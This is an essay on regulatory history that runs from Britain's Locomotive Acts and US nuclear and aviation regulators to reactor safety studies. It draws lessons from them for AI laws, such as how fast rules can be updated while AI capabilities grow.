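By 1860, British farmers and contractors were using traction engines, heavy steam vehicles that hauled loads and worked ploughs. An 1861 act limited them to 10 miles per hour on open roads and 5 in towns. It also let people who objected to the engines ask the government to ban them from local roads during the day. Agnew explains that such a ban could stop a ploughing engine from travelling by road to the next field.

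Engine owners and farmers campaigned against the bans, and Parliament passed a new act in 1865. It lowered the speed limits to 4 miles per hour in the country and 2 in towns. It also required each engine to have a crew of three. One of them had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag, warn riders and signal the driver to stop if necessary.

The Independent attributes the 1865 act to lobbying by railways and the operators of horse-drawn carriages. Both groups may well have welcomed it, but Agnew's account shows that people who used the engines also wanted the law changed. Legislators were also concerned about safety. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* cites a debate in which members described fatal accidents and engines nine feet wide on roads twelve feet wide. Acton Ayrton objected that very slow engines would obstruct traffic more, and thought 10 miles per hour might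 be better than 2 in London.

*Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that Parliament was really regulating the dangers of horses. A horse can bolt, whereas an engine is much less likely to escape its driver's control. That argument is only partly right, because a noisy engine could make someone else's horse bolt, and having a person walk ahead was a sensible precaution.

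The 1865 act's more lasting mistake was its definition, which covered every road vehicle "propelled by Steam or any other than Animal Power". When light petrol cars arrived from France and Germany in the early 1890s, their drivers therefore had to follow rules meant for engines weighing up to 14 tons.

Parliament had loosened the rules slightly in 1878. It dropped the national requirement for a flag and required the attendant to walk only 20 yards ahead, but it kept the speed limits and let counties add their own restrictions. In 1896 it exempted vehicles under three tons from the older acts and allowed them up to 14 miles per hour, unless the authorities set a lower limit. Motorists celebrated with a drive from London to Brighton. Montgomery's *A red flag for one of motoring's most persistent myths* disputes the popular belief that the drive marked the end of the flag.

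Many writers have blamed the acts for Britain's late start in car manufacturing. *Boiler Wrecks* repeats the charge but does not try to prove it. Petrol cars appeared only in the mid-1880s, so the acts could have held them back for about ten years at most. Harry Lawson registered Britain's first car manufacturing group in November 1895, a year before the new law took effect. Some historians think the acts mattered little and point out that cheap coal and efficient steam engines gave British engineers less reason to develop petrol engines.

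*The Losing Battle, 1861–81* (Nicholson, 1982) says that the number of steam vehicles grew faster after the 1861 act, which recognised them in law and ended discriminatory tolls. Later restrictions probably discouraged car buyers in the early 1890s, since few people would pay for a car that could legally go no faster than a brisk walk. But the delay in adopting cars probably lasted only a few years, and it had other causes as well.

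### Promoting and policing the same industry

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the job of both encouraging commercial nuclear power and making it safe. Congress had practical reasons for combining the two jobs. The AEC already employed or funded many of the country's reactor specialists, and a serious accident would have hurt the industry the agency was trying to build.

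The law required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to both promote and regulate nuclear power, which *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) calls a "statutory conflict of interest". The AEC devoted most of its attention and resources to promotion and to its third main function, nuclear weapons. Congress was a weak check because it usually deferred to its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. When that committee agreed with the AEC, few others in Congress could challenge them.

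The conflict between the AEC's two jobs was already visible in 1956, when fear of delay helped the Fermi reactor get its construction permit. In 1961 the AEC separated its regulatory staff from the managers who ran its other programmes, but both groups still answered to the same commissioners. By the early 1970s many critics no longer trusted the AEC to judge reactor safety, and its hearings on emergency cooling added to their distrust.

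Congress divided the agency in October 1974. From January 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handled licensing and safety, while the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and weapons. Congress and the president wanted to end the conflict of interest, but after the oil embargo of 1973 they also wanted an agency that could develop other sources of energy.

When Congress separated the job of regulating nuclear power from that of promoting it, the NRC inherited much of the AEC's regulatory staff and most of its rules. The presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island accident concluded that some of the AEC's promotional attitude had survived at the NRC.

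The two jobs stayed together for longer in American aviation. The 1958 act that created the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told it to promote civil aviation as well as regulate it. After a fire in an airliner's cargo hold in 1988, accident investigators urged the FAA to require smoke detectors and extinguishers in holds of that type. The FAA decided the equipment would cost too much for the benefit. In May 1996 a fire broke out in the same type of hold on a ValuJet airliner. The plane crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board.

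That October, Congress made safety the FAA's highest priority and removed the word "promoting" from its duties. The FAA must still encourage civil aviation, so the separation was incomplete.

An agency concerned only with safety would also have had to weigh the cost of detectors, so the ValuJet crash does not prove that the promotional duty led to deaths. But outsiders could not tell whether the FAA had rejected detectors on their merits or to save the airlines money. Ending the duty did not solve every problem. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, congressional investigators criticised the FAA for relying too heavily on Boeing employees to certify the aircraft.

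### The argument for waiting

These failures strengthen the case for leaving a new technology alone until its effects are clearer. A regulator that waits can see which harms occur, and victims can still use ordinary laws on fraud and negligence. A premature rule may be hard to remove, as British motorists found. AEI adds the example of European broadband, where regulators made network owners share their lines with competitors, as if the owners were old telephone monopolies. It argues that this discouraged companies from building rival fibre and cable networks.

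The best case for waiting is American policy on the early internet. In 1996 Congress passed Section 230, which protected websites from most liability for what their users posted and declared that the internet should remain "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". The Clinton administration's 1997 plan for electronic commerce said that the private sector should lead and governments should avoid unnecessary restrictions.

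American companies went on to dominate web search, online shopping and social media. Hardly anyone in 1996 could have described these businesses accurately, so detailed rules written then would probably have fit the wrong kinds of business.

However, the government also played an active part. Section 230 changed the law on who could sue whom, and the government had paid for much of the early network. Federal rules also stopped telephone companies from shutting out firms that sent data over their lines. The United States also had a large domestic market and plenty of investors, so it is hard to say how much of the success came from restraint.

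*Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says the policy has left the law on who pays when software causes harm poorly defined. Many disputes depend on licence agreements that users must accept. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, prosecutors charged the driver supervising it and not the company, although the software had failed to recognise the victim.

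Political agreement also became harder to reach. In 2015, 74% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country. Opinions on regulation began to diverge after the 2016 election. Many Democrats now want to change Section 230 so that platforms remove more harmful content, while many Republicans want platforms to remove less. Congress knows much more about social media than it did in 1996 but finds it harder to act, which is the second half of Collingridge's dilemma.

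The danger of waiting to regulate depends largely on whether people can repair the harm that occurs in the meantime. A customer cheated by an early online shop could in principle recover the money. The deaths caused by an untested medicine in 1937 were irreversible, and nobody can reliably recall a dangerous AI model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

Waiting is also more useful if the regulator gathers evidence in the meantime. Britain's railway inspectors spent decades investigating accidents before Parliament gave them stronger powers, so by 1889 they knew what to require. Voluntary schemes may not produce such knowledge. According to CSIS, many companies joined a federal programme for sharing information about cyber threats, but few shared anything helpful.

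### The same mistakes in AI rules

Current AI laws mostly avoid the Treasury's mistake with the safety guard. California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice let developers choose their own safeguards. The EU's AI Act requires AI-generated images, audio and text to carry a machine-readable mark but does not specify the technique.

California's vetoed SB 1047 relied more on a single safeguard, the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. This is a sensible precaution for models on a company's own servers. But, like the safety guard, it could give false confidence, because a developer can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded or stolen. One bill in Congress would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but that order would have the same limitation.

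The EU came close to repeating the error of the Locomotive Acts. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it classified AI systems mainly by their intended use, such as screening job applicants. That did not suit models like the one behind ChatGPT, which have thousands of uses. Legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models before they passed the act in 2024, so the correction took about three years, compared with thirty for the Locomotive Acts. Compute thresholds may also need correcting as training becomes more efficient.

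Governments have made less progress in separating promotion from oversight. In the United States, the Commerce Department promotes exports of American AI and also houses CAISI, the body that tests models. The main bills in Congress would put a new AI regulator in the same department. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the ministry responsible for expanding the country's AI industry. The European Commission enforces the AI Act and also helps pay for AI computing centres.

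Governments are also important customers of AI companies. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. An administration that relies on a company's model for military work may hesitate to order the company to withdraw it. But a large customer can demand safety tests and access that no law requires, so buying AI could strengthen oversight if officials made those demands.

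Congress could reduce the conflict by giving the AI regulator its own leadership and budget, outside the Commerce Department. The regulator would need to hire some people from AI companies and from the agencies that promote them, because few others know enough about the technology. The NRC's early years suggest that it should also hire people from elsewhere.

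## Revising rules as knowledge grew

Steamboat inspectors got rid of the Evans guard mainly by no longer enforcing the law. American reactor regulators corrected their rules more openly, but took more than twenty years, from a 1957 study of accident consequences to the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

### A worst case without a probability

In 1957, experts could not agree on the probability of a major reactor accident, but WASH-740 estimated the consequences. If a reactor lost its cooling water and both the emergency cooling and the containment failed, the accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Opponents of nuclear power quoted these figures for years.

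In 1964 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to update the study. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, calls this request a major mistake. Reactors had grown and held more radioactive material, so the new results were worse, with perhaps 45,000 deaths in the worst case. The AEC hoped that a low probability would make them less alarming, and it obtained two estimates:

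- The Planning Research Corporation, working from limited operating data, concluded that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation. A country with 1,000 reactors might therefore have two a year.
- A mixture of failure data, system diagrams and judgment gave a chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per reactor per year.

The estimates differed by a factor of at least 200,000. The higher figure was an upper limit, and a short operating record can't support a much lower limit. The AEC's regulatory staff decided the estimates were useless, and the agency did not publish the update.

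### Larger reactors and the containment problem

The AEC's site criteria assumed that the containment building would stay intact. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards began to doubt this in mid-1965, because a large reactor's steel pressure vessel might break apart and damage the building. In the summer of 1966 the committee also became concerned about a molten core, while reviewing a third reactor at Dresden, Illinois, and a second at Indian Point, which would be three times as large as the first.

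Fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, and a larger core produces more. Manufacturers had not enlarged their containment buildings in proportion. If the emergency cooling failed, molten fuel might melt through the steel reactor vessel and then the concrete floor. Engineers called this the "China syndrome" because the fuel would be moving down into the earth, as if toward China.

Neither manufacturer had a sure way to stop a molten core, so both improved the emergency cooling instead. The committee approved the two reactors but drafted a letter calling for designs that could survive a meltdown. The AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, asked the committee to hold the letter while a task force studied the problem. William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory led the task force, and six of its other members came from industry. The AEC wanted a report in about two months but published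 it a year later, in October 1967.

Ergen's group could not be certain that a containment building would hold after a meltdown, but thought existing cooling systems could prevent one. According to Walker, the group was the first to admit publicly in an official report that containment might fail after a loss of coolant. The AEC did not mention this possibility in its press release.

The AEC was also drafting general design criteria, a list of broad requirements for new reactors. It published 27 criteria in November 1965 and 70 in July 1967. Many of the new ones covered emergency cooling and the reactor vessel. However, the longer list was less strict about containment. Wellock says the 1965 draft required the containment to hold even if the emergency cooling failed completely, while the 1967 version required only a "substantial margin". The industry's trade association and the manufacturer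 Westinghouse each suggested changes to 68 of the 70 criteria, mostly because of vague words such as "appropriate". The AEC reduced the list to 55 in 1971.

### The emergency cooling rule

Regulators now relied on emergency cooling that nobody had tested in a real accident. The AEC was building a small reactor in Idaho where researchers would deliberately cause a loss of coolant. In 1965 it expected to run the main test in early 1969, but by 1970 the date had slipped to late 1974. The contractor had managed the project badly, and the AEC had changed the purpose of the tests, imposed stricter construction standards, and moved research money to breeder reactors.

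In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran small-scale tests with an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the water escape through a break and then injected emergency coolant, but steam pressure kept the coolant away from the core, and about 90% of it flowed out through the same break. The tests showed that engineers could not rely on their computer models to predict what would happen. They did not show that a real system would fail, because the test apparatus had only one cooling loop, while commercial reactors had two to four.

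Oak Ridge researchers also reported that the metal tubes that hold the fuel became brittle in tests after two minutes at 2,500°F or 35 minutes at 1,950°F. Manufacturers had thought the tubes would survive at temperatures up to 2,700°F. Brittle tubes could shatter and block the flow of water.

The AEC tried to keep the Idaho results private while its staff reviewed them, but the Washington Post reported them on 26 May 1971. On 19 June, three days before a congressional hearing on licensing, the agency issued interim criteria, although its staff had not finished their review. The fuel tubes had to stay below 2,300°F, and manufacturers had to assume that coolant injected during the first stage of the accident would escape. Some plants would have to reduce their peak power, by an estimated 7% or 8% at Turkey Point in Florida.

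That December a licensing board decided it did not have enough information about emergency cooling to license the second Indian Point reactor. In January 1972 the AEC opened a national hearing, where critics cross-examined experts from the AEC and the manufacturers. The hearing lasted until July 1973 and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. It also revealed that some of the AEC's own specialists doubted the interim criteria.

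The final rule, announced in December 1973, lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F. It also limited how much of the metal could react with steam and required the core to keep a shape that water could cool. Manufacturers had to use cautious assumptions in their calculations, such as 20% more heat from radioactive decay than the standard estimate. The Idaho reactor ran its first loss-of-coolant test with nuclear fuel in December 1978, and the fuel stayed cooler than analysts had predicted. In 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had replaced the AEC as regulator, allowed more realistic calculations if companies accounted for the uncertainty.

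### Fault trees

The cooling rule still focused on large pipe breaks. To look for other dangerous failures, engineers could use fault trees, which Bell Labs developed in 1962 for America's ballistic missiles. An analyst starts with an unwanted event and works back to the component failures that could cause it. If several parts must all fail, the analyst multiplies their probabilities of failure, provided the failures are independent. If any one failure is enough, the analyst adds the probabilities, which is accurate enough when they are small.

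Suppose that emergency cooling fails if both its pumps fail or if the power fails. Each pump fails in one emergency out of 100, and the power in one out of 1,000:

both pumps fail = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

cooling fails ≈ 0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0011

A third pump would lower the total only to about 0.0010, while a second independent power supply would lower it to about 0.0001. An engineer can therefore use the tree to see which improvement is worth paying for. But if technicians have left the valves to both pumps closed in one emergency out of 500, this adds 0.002, for a total of 0.0031, and human error becomes the largest part of the risk.

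An event tree works in the other direction, from an initial fault to its possible results. If a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 years of reactor operation and a small leak occurs once in 100 years, then

large break without cooling = 0.0001 × 0.0031 ≈ one in 3.2 million per year

small leak without cooling = 0.01 × 0.0031 ≈ one in 32,000 per year

In this invented example, the small leak is 100 times more likely to damage the core than the large break, which regulators had chosen as their standard accident.

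The method can give absurd answers if the analyst wrongly assumes failures are independent. General Electric put the odds of a reactor failing to shut down after a routine disturbance at less than one in 400 trillion. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the advisory committee, estimated that about one shutdown attempt in 1,000 would fail, because a single defect could disable all the duplicate parts. One such defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

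### The Reactor Safety Study

The AEC attempted a full calculation partly because of legal pressure. In the *Calvert Cliffs* decision of July 1971, a federal appeals court ordered it to consider more hazards in its environmental reviews. The Environmental Protection Agency then pressed the AEC to justify leaving out the worst accidents. A lawyer for antinuclear groups also threatened to sue for the unpublished update of WASH-740, and the AEC released it in 1973.

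In March 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor, to lead the Reactor Safety Study, which eventually employed nearly 60 experts and cost several million dollars. The commissioners hoped to reassure the public, and in 1973 Rasmussen gave them a rough estimate that the chance of a meltdown with serious health effects was one in a million.

The August 1974 draft estimated the overall probability of a meltdown at one in 17,000 per reactor per year, or an average of one every 170 years in a country with 100 reactors. It found that most meltdowns would do little harm to the public. The largest contributors to the risk were small leaks, human error and single causes that disabled several systems at once.

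Critics attacked the final report of 1975 for incomplete data, faulty calculations and too little outside review. They particularly objected to its summary, which compared the report's uncertain estimates with well-measured risks such as plane crashes. A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that the method was sound but that the report greatly understated its uncertainty. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said the overall risk estimate was unreliable.

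Ten weeks later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and let cooling water escape. The operators misunderstood their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The Reactor Safety Study had pointed to this combination of a small leak and human error, so its reputation recovered and the NRC began to use its findings in regulation.

The accident supported the study's list of weak points better than its estimate of how likely a meltdown was. American commercial reactors had by then operated for a combined total of roughly 450 years. If the chance of a meltdown was one in 17,000 per reactor per year, the chance of one happening in that time was only about 3%. Either the industry was unlucky or the estimate was too low, and one accident is not enough evidence to tell which.

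### What made regulators revise the rules

| Trigger | Event | Change that followed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger design | Dresden and Indian Point reviews, summer 1966 | Draft list of 70 design criteria, July 1967 | About a year |
| New data | Idaho cooling tests, late 1970 | Interim cooling criteria, June 1971 | About 7 months |
| Court decision | *Calvert Cliffs*, July 1971 | Draft Reactor Safety Study, August 1974 | About 3 years |
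| Public hearing | Cooling hearing, from January 1972 | Final cooling rule, December 1973 | About 2 years |
| Accident | Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Emergency planning rule, August 1980 | About 17 months |

The test results led to the quickest change, but the advisory committee had been asking for better evidence on cooling since 1966. The AEC hurried in 1971 largely because the results had become public and its licensing boards needed an answer.

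None of these changes followed a schedule. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for American health, safety and environmental programmes that practised planned adaptation, meaning that they committed to revising a rule as knowledge improved and also worked to produce that knowledge. They found only a handful. One was the air quality standard for fine particles. The law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review the standard every five years, though the agency has often missed the deadline. The agency also pays for research on the particles' health effects.

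The AEC paid for research but set no dates for reconsidering its rules, so a delayed experiment could postpone a correction indefinitely. The National Institutes of Health came closer to scheduling such reviews when it added to its DNA guidelines a procedure for revising them regularly. Even a compulsory review can be slow if the regulator has a large backlog, as the twenty-two-year review of older drugs showed.

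### How much AI changes in 35 months

The AEC took about 35 months to go from its first proposed reactor site criteria to the final version. One way to judge whether AI regulators could work at that pace is to look at the time horizons of AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model is expected to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%.

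Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. In 35 months that gives

number of doublings = 35 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 9.7

growth = 2^9.7 ≈ 830 times

If the trend continued, the length of tasks that models can do would grow from one hour to 830 hours, about five months of full-time work. At the seven-month doubling time that METR (2026) gives for 2019 to 2025, it would grow to 32 hours.

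The recent rate seems to be a fairly reliable description of the tests. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons were less certain. A systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The trend is harder to interpret outside the tests, which consist largely of software tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's trend with data from inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times longer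 than the horizon OpenAI measured in its own work. If practical ability grew at the same rate as test results, that gap would amount to a delay of about 18 months, but Naam argues that the gap is widening.

Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that can do tasks 830 times longer is also not 830 times more dangerous.

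The calculation suggests that a rule tied to a particular test could be out of date before a three-year procedure was finished. A dangerous-capability test made up of one-day tasks might be too hard for any model when officials proposed it, and so easy by the time it took effect that it no longer distinguished between models. A duty to report break-ins would stay useful much longer, because it doesn't depend on how long a task a model can do.

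### Update powers in AI laws

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission change the compute threshold for systemic risk fairly quickly, by adopting a delegated act that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. At the current rate, time horizons would double once or twice in those three to six months, and the Commission would also need time to draft the change. Reviews of the whole act are much slower. The Commission must report by August 2029 and every four years after that, and time horizons would double about 13 times in four years.

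California's SB 53 requires annual recommendations for new definitions, but changing a definition requires a new law. If the first recommendations arrive in January 2027 and legislators pass an ordinary bill that year, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. Large developers must also review their own safety frameworks at least once a year. The frameworks can change faster than the definitions, but the developer decides what to change.

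The US Congress may be slower still. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. If Congress passed a law with a fixed technical limit, it might not change that limit for years. Senator Cantwell's framework would reduce this problem, because the National Institute of Standards and Technology could revise its standards without a new act.

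The FRONTIER Act would vary its requirements with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A measure of company size should stay useful longer than the bill's compute threshold, because more efficient training reduces the compute a model needs but not the size of its developer. But a small company with a very capable model might face fewer requirements.

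Congress can also put an expiry date in a law. The June draft that Roll Call described would have overridden state laws for three years, after which the override would have lapsed unless Congress renewed it. An expiry date is riskier for a safety requirement, because the protection would end if legislators could not agree in time.

### The cost of changing the rules

Representative Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's sponsor, promised developers "clear rules of the road". Nuclear companies had wanted clear rules too. In November 1966 a General Electric manager told regulators that the industry feared their new safety demands would cause delays, confusion over contracts and extra cost. Rules kept changing during construction, and by 1976 regulators had required 64 upgrades at one plant. The oldest reactor at Indian Point closed because its owner could not reasonably install the emergency cooling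 that the new rule required.

Part of this cost arose because companies ordered much larger reactors before they had experience with the previous designs, so regulators kept finding new problems in plants already under construction. Leaving the rule unchanged would have saved the owners money, but it would also have left the cooling problem in place.

AI developers should find it easier in one way to adapt to new rules than reactor operators did. An electricity company expected to run a reactor for decades, while AI companies replace their models within months, so a regulator can often apply a new requirement to the next model instead of making a company rebuild the old one. But companies would still have to pay for new tests, legal advice and staff training each time the rules changed.

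Frequent revision also gives companies and governments more chances to weaken a rule. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* notes that the European Commission announced plans to revise the AI Act before it was fully in force, apparently under pressure from the Trump administration. The article still favours rules that officials can adjust as they learn, but warns that institutions usually prefer stability because agreement is hard to reach.

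Regulators can limit the disruption by announcing review dates in advance, publishing the evidence for each change, and giving firms time to adapt. In 1971 the AEC gave the owners of older reactors until July 1974 to improve their emergency cooling, and let some newer plants keep running at reduced power. An AI regulator could similarly restrict the riskiest uses of an existing model while its developer worked to meet a new requirement.
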